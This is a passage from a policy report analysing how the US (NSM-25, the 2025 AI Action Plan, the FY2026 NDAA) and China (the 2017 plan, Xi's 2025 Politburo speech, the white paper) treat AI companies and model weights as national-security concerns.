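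The deciding factor is therefore how much money and effort a thief would save. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) cites an estimate of $130 million, including labour, for training Gemini Ultra, a Google DeepMind model. A thief who stole the weights would avoid almost all of that cost, while one who stole only the training code would still have to pay for the training. Stealing the code might save a lot or very little, depending on how much of its content was already public, which is presumably why Biden included code only in some cases.

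Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the term "critical technical artifacts" because it extended concern beyond weights to other sensitive property, such as algorithms. This reads the term a little too broadly. A general improvement in training methods is not specific to one model or family, and the instruction to CFIUS lists "algorithmic improvements" separately from critical technical artifacts, which suggests they are different. The distinction has little practical effect because CFIUS had to consider both, and the policy of protecting AI intellectual property also covers both.

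### Spying on the spies

The White House described the memorandum in stronger terms than its public text supports. Biden ordered a review and recommendations in section 3.2. The White House wrote in its fact sheet of the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), that the memorandum already makes "collection on our competitors' operations against our AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority". Sullivan said that it made "addressing adversary threats" to the sector a top-tier priority, and that this would mean more resources and personnel. The phrase "top-tier" does not appear in the public text.

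The fact sheet also says that agencies will give AI developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. The memorandum's public text does not specifically order this. It sets a general policy of helping private organisations where necessary, and instructs several agencies to publish unclassified guidance on AI security where appropriate. Public guidance on common weaknesses is much less useful to a laboratory than a private warning that a particular group is trying to break in.

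The sentence about collection gives priority to intelligence on competitors' operations against American AI. For example, if a hacking unit of China's People's Liberation Army were preparing to break into an American laboratory, the NSA might intercept the unit's messages, learn which employees it plans to deceive, and have the laboratory warned. The American signals intelligence order of 2022 plainly allows this, since its listed objectives include protection against foreign espionage. The sentence does not give priority to spying on foreign AI itself, such as finding out how Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models.

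In practice, the two subjects can overlap. Section 3.2 includes investment schemes and research collaborations among the methods of foreign collection, so an investment fund or a university could be part of an operation against American AI. A foreign laboratory could be too. If the NSA suspected a Chinese company of using stolen American model weights, it could argue that searching the company's network was a way to investigate the theft. Its analysts would then also see the company's own work.

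NSM-25 also has a classified annex. On a call with reporters the day before the release, a senior official said that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats" (White House, *Background Press Call*, 2024). According to the public text, the annex covers ways to counter adversaries' use of AI where it threatens national security. The annex must also assign tasks to agencies, because Biden required them to report on those tasks every year.

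Biden may have set the top-tier priority in the annex, or the White House may have been announcing the result it expected from the 90-day review. The public record does not show which.

The fact sheet also refers to actions "to track and counter adversary development and use of AI for national security purposes". The public text orders no such tracking, so those actions are probably in the annex. Tracking a rival's AI development is different from watching its spies, and because private companies build most of China's frontier models, it could well involve collecting information on those companies. The annex may therefore make foreign AI laboratories an intelligence collection priority, but nothing public confirms this.

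### What the memorandum left to the companies

The memorandum's public text does not make AI laboratories, their models or their weights government property, and does not use the phrase "strategic asset". The phrase comes from Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wrote that the government evidently saw AI companies as "a strategic asset that should be protected". Her description is a fair summary of the policy in section 3.2.

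Biden did not classify the companies' work either. The memorandum comes closest to doing so in its instructions on nuclear risk. The Energy Department was to test whether frontier models could produce dangerous nuclear knowledge, then advise the President on any steps needed to protect "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The law uses this term for secret information on matters such as nuclear weapons design, and the government has long held that such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. If a commercial model produced a bomb design, that output might therefore be secret, but the rest of the company's work would stay unclassified.

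The memorandum also imposed no new security duties on the companies. The AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, was to test at least two frontier models before their release, but only if developers cooperated. It also had to write guidance for developers on managing risks, covering five required topics. Most concerned the misuse of models. None dealt specifically with protecting model weights from theft, although one covered testing whether security measures work. When a reporter on the press call asked about making the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, an official replied that the memorandum was about the government's commitments on its own use of AI.

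Part of the explanation is that Biden would have needed statutory authority to bind companies, as he had for the 2023 reporting order. That order was still in force in October 2024, so companies already had to tell the government how they protected their model weights.

The companies' workforce was another obstacle to treating laboratories like weapons plants. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and the Council of Economic Advisers found that non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-relevant doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Classifying frontier research would have shut many researchers out of their own projects. In the memorandum, Biden instead called the lawful entry of skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority, subject to "all appropriate vetting". Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS noted that he had left open what vetting was appropriate.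 The next section includes insiders among the ways foreign states have obtained American research, so the omission left a real problem unresolved.

### How much the technological edge was worth

Biden placed only light demands on companies, even though he wrote in section 1(f) that ceding America's technological edge would "greatly harm American national security". The main danger he described there was that government agencies might fail to adopt AI quickly or to keep American AI safe and trustworthy. But he also wrote that the expertise and computing power behind the technology were largely in private hands, so the country could lose part of its edge through a theft from a company.

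Other officials made the connection more directly. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Brainard (2024), Biden's chief economic adviser, described American leadership in the most advanced models as "vital for our national security in coming years". Sullivan said the large technology companies had given America "a real national security lead" because they were American. On that view, a company contributes to national defence by being ahead, even if it has never sold anything to the army.

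Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the military case was less developed than such language suggested. He wrote that the memorandum did not specify which military applications the best models would make possible, and that their uses in command decisions and logistics were still largely unproven. The memorandum also left out the smaller models that run on drones and other hardware. NSM-25 was partly an attempt to bring about military benefits that, in October 2024, were still mostly predicted.

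Section 4 told defence and intelligence agencies to remove obstacles to buying and using AI, and Sullivan wanted the most advanced systems in government service soon after companies had built them. The Energy Department was to arrange secure ways to move companies' proprietary models into its testing facilities. Once a commercial model runs inside a military system, or a nuclear agency's laboratory holds a copy, a foreign intelligence service has an ordinary military reason to study it. These provisions probably matter more than the general language about a technological edge in judging whether an AI laboratory is a legitimate target for spies, because they change what the product is used for.

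It was unclear whether the companies were ready to be targets of that kind. Egan doubted that data centres could fully keep out sophisticated state hackers without more help from the national security agencies. CSIS cited a breach at the chip designer Nvidia, reported in 2022, in which a criminal group took chip designs, source code and the login details of more than 71,000 employees. A state intelligence service could presumably do at least as much, even to one of the industry's richest companies.

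CSIS described the policy correctly when it concluded that NSM-25 extended American counterintelligence to the main AI companies. In practice, the companies' protection depended on money and staff, which the memorandum did not supply. Section 8 made the whole memorandum subject to the funds that Congress provided. It also ruled out any enforceable right against the government, so a laboratory that lost its weights could not rely on NSM-25 to sue over the failure to protect it.

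CSIS also expected analysts in China and Russia to study the memorandum closely. The memorandum does not name China, but readers in Beijing would easily have recognized their country as the competitor it refers to.

### Deadlines under a new president

The review of intelligence priorities was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump returned to office, and the list of weak points in the supply chain was due on 22 April. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had warned in October 2024 that any deadline after 20 January would depend on the next administration's willingness to continue the work.

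On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order but left NSM-25 in place. The revoking order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), told the new National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden and recommend within 45 days, by 6 March, which to rescind. On 14 March, Trump's (2025) *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* revoked 18 more of Biden's measures. These included two national security memoranda, one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms transfers, but not NSM-25.

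The memorandum was still in place in April, according to Brianna Rosen, host of the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*. Her guest Joshua Geltzer, former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, said that everyone was waiting for the results of the review. That spring, the NSA still had a standing instruction to help protect American AI from foreign spies, but it was unclear how long the instruction would last.

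The memorandum survived after the 2023 reporting duty ended. The government therefore still had an official policy of defending the laboratories against foreign intelligence services, but it no longer had a general way to make the laboratories disclose how well defended they were.

At least one of the memorandum's assignments seems to have produced a public result. Biden asked the Council of Economic Advisers to study the AI talent market within 180 days, and the council published a report after 82 days, on 14 January 2025. The council does not appear to cite the memorandum as the reason for the report, but the report covers the assigned subject, and its opening pages link to Brainard's statement on NSM-25. The memorandum also required a framework of rules for agencies' own use of AI, which was published the day Biden signed the memorandum.

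It is harder to establish whether officials completed the section 3.2 tasks. In January 2025, Shaw predicted that the White House would probably finish its recommendations on intelligence priorities before the inauguration. Officials may have completed the tasks without publishing the results, since intelligence priorities are largely secret and a government would not want to publicize the easiest ways to cripple the AI supply chain. CFIUS keeps the details of its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new instruction changed any decision. The agencies' first annual reports on their work under the memorandum, due in July 2025, were addressed to the President, not the public.

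The parts of the memorandum that outsiders could observe were short of resources from the start. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks, all due within a year, for which the AI Safety Institute had full or partial responsibility, and noted that the institute lacked significant funding and staff.

Shaw had expected Trump to keep or expand the provisions on foreign threats, perhaps aiming them more openly at China, and to drop those on bias and discrimination. He also allowed that Trump might find it simpler to repeal the whole document and replace the parts he wanted to keep. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) dismissed it as outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates". NSM-25 had been in force for a little over 19 months, fewer than three of them under Biden, who signed it.

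## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Biden had already made it policy, in NSM-25, to keep a lead in AI. Trump kept that goal, stated it more bluntly, and dropped most of what Biden had asked of companies.

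The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The review would have covered the Commerce Department's unfinished proposal to require quarterly reports from large developers. Three of the President's advisers had 180 days, until 22 July, to submit an action plan.

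The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a "national security imperative" for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, three of his advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, add that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will reap "broad economic and military benefits". They do not separate the economic benefits from the military ones, although the American rule on trade secrets depends on that distinction.

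The plan applies the phrase "national strategic asset" to high-quality scientific data, not to AI models or the companies that build them.

The plan has less legal force than its language suggests. Each part ends in a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", and the three advisers said they aimed to make recommendations that the administration could deliver. The lists assign work to named agencies but mostly set no deadlines, and the plan has no budget. An agency that ignored its assignments would displease the White House but would not break any rule. NSM-25 remained in force, so officials still had to carry out its assignments on foreign spying.

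### Help against hackers and insiders

The passage closest to the subject of spying, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", calls it essential for the government to address security risks to American AI companies and to their talent, intellectual property and systems. Its one-sentence recommendation is for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute) to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to help the companies protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats.

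The recommendation does not require either side to do anything in particular. For example, an intelligence agency might warn a laboratory that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers, but nothing obliges the agency to give that warning or the laboratory to act on it. But the companies seemed willing to take part. Anthropic welcomed the plan's "security coordination" in a statement that the White House reprinted in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

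Janet Egan of CNAS thought the recommendation would fill a real gap, because private companies lack the threat intelligence they need to respond proportionately to threats from sophisticated states. She expected foreign states to have more reason to steal frontier models as training costs rise. Egan wanted the help to reach data centre owners as well as the laboratories, and thought mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary. That seems right, because a voluntary scheme does least to protect companies that don't want to spend money on security.

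Legal and security researchers also worried about the companies' defences. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the emphasis on security because AI laboratories could not yet protect their weights and algorithmic secrets from China or other rivals. Bullock took this assessment from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, so it is an informed opinion, not a security audit's finding. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said a serious version of the recommendation would include a federal programme for sharing information on threats, specialists who test companies' defences by attacking them, and faster declassification of intelligence that companies need.

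The plan recommends an information-sharing centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate warnings about AI-related threats across the country's critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and finance. The centre would mainly help protect companies that use AI. For example, it might warn a power company that attackers had found a way to corrupt the data behind a common forecasting model. AI laboratories could also benefit, but the recommendation does not mention them.

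### Computing power for the military

The plan also recommends that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud providers and other operators to secure "priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency", so that it can make full use of them in a major conflict. The Defense Production Act already lets the President put defence orders ahead of a supplier's other work, but these agreements would settle the details before a crisis.

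This recommendation could do more than any other in the plan to change how a foreign military sees a commercial data centre. A building in Virginia that trains chatbots in peacetime would have an assigned role in war. Even a foreign intelligence service with no interest in the models inside would then have an ordinary military reason to learn how much computing power the building holds, how it connects to the grid and how to get into its network.

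The plan addresses data centre security in two places, one of which is a recommendation to keep foreign adversaries' software and hardware out of the infrastructure that supports American AI, including its energy and telecommunications. The Commerce Department can block such technology under a 2019 executive order, and Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS read the recommendation as a hint that a long-awaited rule for data centres was coming. Such a rule would bind companies, unlike the recommendation itself.

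The other passage sets a much higher standard, but only for data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies. These "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the government's standards institute, NIST, are to write the technical standards with industry. A laboratory that trains its next model in an ordinary commercial data centre would not have to meet them.

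Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS wanted the secure facilities to be used for training and fine-tuning models for military use, not just for running them, because an attacker could also strike at those earlier stages. A spy who copies a model's weights while the company is training it doesn't need to break into the secure building where the military later runs it.

### Testing American models and watching foreign ones

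The plan also gives CAISI the leading role in testing. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Companies can refuse to take part, whereas Biden's 2023 order required them to give the government their own test results. The administration argued for testing on the grounds that American models were the most capable, so their dangers were probably a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have.

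Testing also creates new secrets. A government file on which safeguards fail and how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen would interest a foreign intelligence service, whether or not it could steal the model. Because the government would hold the file, stealing it would resemble the 2015 theft of government personnel records more than the theft of a company's product.

The plan also directs CAISI to examine adversaries' models, including for hidden backdoors, and to assess the state of international competition in AI. CAISI can do much of this by downloading models that Chinese companies have published.

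The plan's most striking recommendation on espionage appears in a section on the slow adoption of AI. It recommends that the intelligence agencies work with the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence" on advanced AI projects abroad that could affect national security. The public text of NSM-25 had called for better intelligence on foreign spies who target American AI, whereas this recommendation covers foreign AI itself. Since private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI run most of China's frontier projects, the American government was publicly recommending that its agencies gather intelligence on foreign AI companies.

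The recommendation does not create a formal collection priority, because a public plan does not change the President's ranked list of intelligence topics. Agencies can also collect intelligence from open sources, without breaking into anything. Oliver Guest of IAPS supported the recommendation because DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had apparently surprised many American policymakers, who could have learned of the company's importance months before from some open sources.

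Even if the agencies use secret methods, the competitive-advantage rule bars the NSA from taking a foreign laboratory's trade secrets to help OpenAI or Google. As worded, the recommendation complies with this rule because it covers only projects with possible security implications. But including CAISI makes the rule harder to follow, because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business and its staff work closely with American laboratories. If the NSA learned how a Chinese company had halved its training costs and told CAISI, officials there would have to assess the discovery without letting it influence their advice to the company's American competitors.

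Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wanted the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department to cooperate more. He wrote that the intelligence agencies usually look abroad while the Commerce Department looks at home, and that the government rarely combines their findings, so it cannot tell whether the country is ahead. Combining them would produce better assessments but would also bring stolen commercial information closer to people who could use it commercially.

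### Protecting models and giving them away

The plan also encourages companies to publish their models' weights. Anyone can download published weights, including the foreign services that the protection clause is meant to keep out.

The administration gave several reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can adapt them without depending on a single supplier. Businesses and governments with sensitive data can run them on their own computers instead of sending the data to an outside company, and academic researchers need access to weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also saw strategic value in open models, which could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It wanted those standards to be American and "founded on American values".

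Caleb Withers of CNAS explained that the need for American open-weight models was urgent because, in July 2025, Chinese ones were ahead in both capability and use. If a bank in Jakarta built its services on a free model, the administration wanted that model to be American rather than Chinese.

The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) goes further than the plan by describing open models as "national security imperatives". The plan credits open models only with "geostrategic value", and Trump's phrase about an imperative refers to technological dominance in general. The plan's support for open models was also modest, consisting mainly of cheaper access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and meetings to help smaller businesses adopt the models. The plan leaves the decision on whether to publish a model "fundamentally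 up to the developer".

That freedom offers one way to reconcile the two policies. The government helps a company guard what it chooses to keep secret, and the company may publish the rest. For example, in August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models and, two days later, released the more capable GPT-5 without publishing its weights. A company that publishes a weaker or older model gives competitors little they could not get elsewhere and may win users worldwide.

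The plan sets no limit on how capable a published model may be. It is hard to explain why spy agencies should help guard the weights of the best American model as vital to national security if the managers of one company may give them to everyone. The third part of the plan also refers to preventing adversaries "from free-riding on our innovation and investment", but a Chinese military laboratory could free-ride by downloading an American open model. Biden's export rule had also exempted published weights, but his officials called that a judgement "for now". Withers thought the plan arguably left room for later restrictions.

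The same problem affects data. The plan encourages federally funded scientists to publish more high-quality datasets, and Chilukuri pointed out that foreign laboratories could use them too.

A company that publishes a model's weights can still keep all the model's other components secret, so spies may still have something to steal. Congress later listed a model's components in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law. Besides weights, the list includes source code, the details of methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software used to check whether the system is trustworthy.

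These secrets matter because a model's weights contain no record of how the company trained it. Someone who downloads a model can run it, adapt it and study its structure, but cannot learn from it how engineers filtered the training data, what they rewarded the model for or which expensive experiments failed. A rival with that knowledge could avoid the same failures. Covino also said that a foreign adversary could benefit from stealing unreleased internal models, and a company that publishes one model may well be testing a stronger one.

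Intruders might also break in to sabotage a model rather than steal it. A saboteur who altered the training data or the weights before publication could put a hidden flaw in every downloaded copy. This risk is greater for open models because the company can't recall the copies.

Many leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so foreign spies have the same reasons to break into them.

### What had happened by the end of 2025

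Bullock wrote on the day of publication that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. Trump signed three related orders that day, on building data centres faster, exporting American AI and keeping ideological bias out of the AI the government buys. None of them implemented the protection clause. Jenny Marron of IAPS asked whether the security recommendations would get their own orders, since agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to choose what to work on.

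CAISI was under similar pressure. No statute established it, so the administration could reorganise or close it. At a House subcommittee hearing in January 2026, the Democratic representative Haley Stevens complained that the 2026 budget had cut $325 million from NIST, CAISI's parent body, according to Lima-Strong's (2026) transcript, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. But at the same hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chairman praised the security assessment of DeepSeek that CAISI had produced in the autumn of 2025.

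Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the hearing that the administration had moved "from strategy to execution". In his written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), he named three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting technology. He did not mention protecting AI companies from theft. Some of that work may have been secret, but he evidently did not consider it one of the plan's main achievements.

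The administration continued to use security language even when the subject was something else. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance".

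By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had won Defense Department contracts. In December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched the GenAI.mil platform to give the armed forces AI from companies such as Google and xAI, as Kraus (2026) reported in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

Congress took the first binding step towards protecting such models in the defence law of 18 December 2025. Section 1513 orders the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then make it a contract requirement. The framework covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The department must also weigh the benefits of security against how much it could slow AI development.

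The law covers a system the department has acquired and "all associated components" involved in developing it, including weights, source code and training data. Read literally, that includes material on a commercial laboratory's own servers as well as the copy it delivers to the Pentagon. But a laboratory can avoid the duty by not selling to the department, and the duty did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the framework had to come before the contract rules. The department's first progress report to Congress was not due until June 2026.

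Another part of the same law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries", whether or not the victim is a military contractor. The agency must identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help an adversary make progress if it gained access to them. Companies may help with the guidance, but the section does not require them to help or to follow it.

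The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counted 103 recommendations in the plan in its audit *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public product for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The center could not verify progress on the other 33 from public sources. A confidential warning to a laboratory would leave little public trace, so the audit is a poor guide to how much help the companies received. The administration did not order agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies until June 2026.

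## How China has classed AI, from the 2017 plan to 2026

China's government called AI a strategic technology in July 2017, eight years before Trump's advisers published their plan for American dominance in AI. Since then, China's leaders have linked AI to national security in Party decisions, a speech by Xi Jinping and a white paper. These texts are harder to compare with American ones than they appear in English, because Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security".

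When Chinese officials write about 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*"), they may mean keeping AI out of foreign hands or keeping society safe from AI. They usually discuss using AI to strengthen the state under the heading of national security (国家安全). Only the aim of keeping AI out of foreign hands resembles the American policy of guarding laboratories against spies, and it gets little space in the main policy texts before 2026.

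### The plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The council called AI "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" and "a new focus of international competition", according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. The council said the main developed countries were already using AI to raise their competitiveness and protect their security, and concluded that China also had to plan for AI at the level of national strategy.

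The council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then, the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. The plan set goals for the government and imposed no duties on companies, which were free to choose their own technical approaches. Legally, it resembles the American action plan of 2025 more than an export rule.

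"Security" in the plan mostly means using AI for state power. The council wanted AI to strengthen national defence and called for "military-civilian integration", with regular contact between companies, universities and the arms industry. It also wanted the military to adopt civilian AI quickly, for uses including command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. That policy gave foreign intelligence services a military reason to study Chinese AI companies years before any of them had built a frontier model.

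The council also wanted to protect society from AI. It listed possible harm to jobs, privacy and social stability, and said that development had to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

Protection from foreigners is a minor theme by comparison. The council called for stronger intellectual property protection in a passage about patents and technical standards, and it wanted research into how AI affects national security and secrecy. But it also made open-source sharing a basic principle, invited foreign companies to open AI research centres in China, and promised to help Chinese companies buy foreign ones, so theft was probably not its chief worry.

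### The Party's security commission and the Third Plenum

On 30 May 2023, five months before Biden signed his AI order, Xi chaired a meeting of the Communist Party's National Security Commission, which coordinates security policy. It was the commission's first since the 2022 Party congress. Those present called for efforts to safeguard political security and improve "the security governance of internet data and artificial ...", according to *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

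In Party usage, "political security" means above all the Party's hold on power. Its mention in the same sentence as AI suggests that the leaders were worried about what AI might do inside China, for example by spreading material the censors had not approved. Six weeks later, regulators published rules that required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

The commission adopted two documents at the meeting, one on monitoring security risks and the other on explaining national security to the public. The line about AI was an instruction to officials rather than a rule, though it had unusual authority because the Premier and other top leaders are the commission's deputy heads.

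The Party's Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, took up AI again at its Third Plenum in July 2024. The national security chapter of the decision it adopted has one clause on AI, a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Central Committee was treating AI as a hazard to the public, since the clause appears in a passage on public safety, after workplace accidents, food, drugs and biosafety (Xinhua, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, 2024, official English version).

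China Media Project (2024), a research group that studies China's official media, took the decision as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, though commentators noted that the document as a whole had few specifics. A single clause does not commit the Party to much, but it gave ministries a reason to start work, since the Party expects the government and the legislature to carry out the Central Committee's decisions. Those decisions are not laws, and companies cannot be fined for ignoring them.

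The chapters on the economy and technology are more relevant to private laboratories. Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary*, a bilingual selection of passages, includes a promise to support "capable private companies" in leading major national technology projects and to open more of the state's research facilities to them. A private company that leads a national project is harder to describe as purely commercial, even if it never works for the army. The Central Committee also called for a system to detect and respond to risks to "scientific and technological security" (科技安全).

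### Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Party, held a study session on AI. It holds study sessions about every six weeks, but had held only one on AI before, in October 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official summary. Xi spoke after a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University.

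Xinhua's summary is the fullest public account of the speech. It has no legal force, allocates no money and sets no deadlines. It matters because officials and companies use such summaries to work out what Xi wants.

Xi called AI a "strategic technology" (战略性技术), as the State Council had in 2017. The State Council had written that AI would lead in the future, but Xi said it was already leading a new round of technological revolution and industrial change. He wanted China to seize the initiative, and most of his instructions were about doing so without depending on foreigners.

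The official term for this is 自立自强, which combines self-reliance with self-strengthening. Xi told officials to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software, and to build AI hardware and software that work together and are 自主可控, or "autonomously controllable". That would mean, for example, training models on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, called the session more bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. He also thought China and the United States could no longer turn back from building separate AI systems, however much Washington might relax its export controls.

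Self-reliance is meant to protect a country from foreign governments cutting off its supplies. American officials worry more about foreigners copying what American companies have made. Domestic chips might reduce the risk of hidden foreign backdoors, but they would not stop a bribed engineer from stealing a model's weights.

Xi also called for full use of the 新型举国体制, which CSET translates as the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities". CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* translates it as "new national system", and the official English text, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide". The older phrase, without the word for "new", describes how China concentrated state resources on goals such as building nuclear weapons and winning Olympic medals.

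The new version leaves more to the market. Xi said companies should lead the innovation system, working with universities, research institutes and users. The state would help with tax policy, government contracts, finance, computing power and data. A laboratory such as DeepSeek could therefore benefit from public support and serve a national goal while remaining private. This policy makes it hard to draw a clear line between China's commercial AI and its state AI.

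The translations differ in other ways that affect how threatening Xi sounds. In CSET's version he calls on China to "win superiority" in AI, which could be a military aim, while Xinhua's says "secure a competitive edge". The Chinese word, 优势, is an ordinary word for advantage. CSET's translation also omits a sentence, found in the Chinese text and the other two English versions, in which Xi admits to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. Readers who rely on CSET alone miss that he wanted self-reliance mainly because China was behind.

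Xi gave one paragraph to the dangers of AI. He said it brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he asked for faster work on laws, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He wanted to ensure that AI was 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable). Translators render 安全 as either "safe" or "secure". Xi ended by calling AI an international public good and promising to help developing countries build their own abilities.

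The summary does not mention foreign spies or stolen technology. Intellectual property comes up once, in a list of policies to support the industry.

### What specialists found new, old and missing

Eight specialists commented on the session for DigiChina's *Forum*. Several picked out the paragraph on risk as the newest part. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, wrote that the Chinese leadership had never called AI risks "unprecedented" before, and that safety usually gets only a sentence or two in high-level texts. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered the paragraph Xi's most direct acknowledgement of safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon.

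Wagner and Zhou were less sure that it would speed anything up, because the agencies that write China's technical standards already had detailed work plans. They pointed out that AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and a revised national emergency plan from February 2025 had referred to similar warning and response systems. In their view, Xi had put more emphasis on an existing policy without changing its direction.

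Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little China's approach had changed, given how much the technology had changed. Xi's demand for safe, reliable and controllable AI was already in the 2017 plan. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, saw the same continuity in industrial policy. In her view, DeepSeek's success that winter had not persuaded Xi to take over the sector or to abandon the mix of state support and private initiative.

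Toner also noted that Xi did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at nearly all intellectual work. Zheng, the invited lecturer, is known for research on computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not the fastest-moving areas at the time. Wagner and Zhou added that Xi had not said which risks he had in mind. Chinese rules then dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, though some of the country's security experts had begun to discuss threats to human survival.

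In his speech, Xi called AI in general strategic, from factory robots to chatbots, and did not single out the most capable systems or the companies that make them. Biden's order, by contrast, picked out models trained with a certain amount of computing power, and his memorandum defined a frontier model by its performance.

The contributors disagreed about what kind of competition Xi thought he was in. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued that Chinese leaders probably regarded falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He described Xi's call for domestic chips and software as a direct response to American policies such as the AI Diffusion Rule, and concluded that the contest for "AI supremacy" was under way. Loke thought Xi expected to win by spreading the use of AI throughout the economy, and that this explained why the government had not put most of its resources behind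 a few chosen companies racing towards AGI.

Xi's words fit Loke's account of the goal better, since Xi stressed practical applications throughout and never mentioned AGI. Triolo is persuasive about the chips, because earlier US controls on advanced chips gave Xi reason enough to want a domestic supply, even though the United States abandoned the Diffusion Rule 18 days after the session. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute took a position between them, writing that Chinese officials seemed tacitly willing to accept AGI if it was economically useful and came with basic safeguards. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, warned against treating any of this as unique to China, because governments everywhere were trying to depend less on others.

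If Loke is right, secrecy about model weights should matter less to Beijing than to Washington. A government that expects to gain from widespread use of AI has some reason to let its companies publish their models, as many Chinese companies do.

### The white paper of May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on national security, which appears in Chinese and English in Foreign Languages Press' *China’s National Security in the New Era* (2025). The paper, which explains policy but is not binding, sets out Xi's "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观). This approach also covers food supplies, epidemics and the deep sea, so calling AI a security matter sets it apart less in China than it would in the United States.

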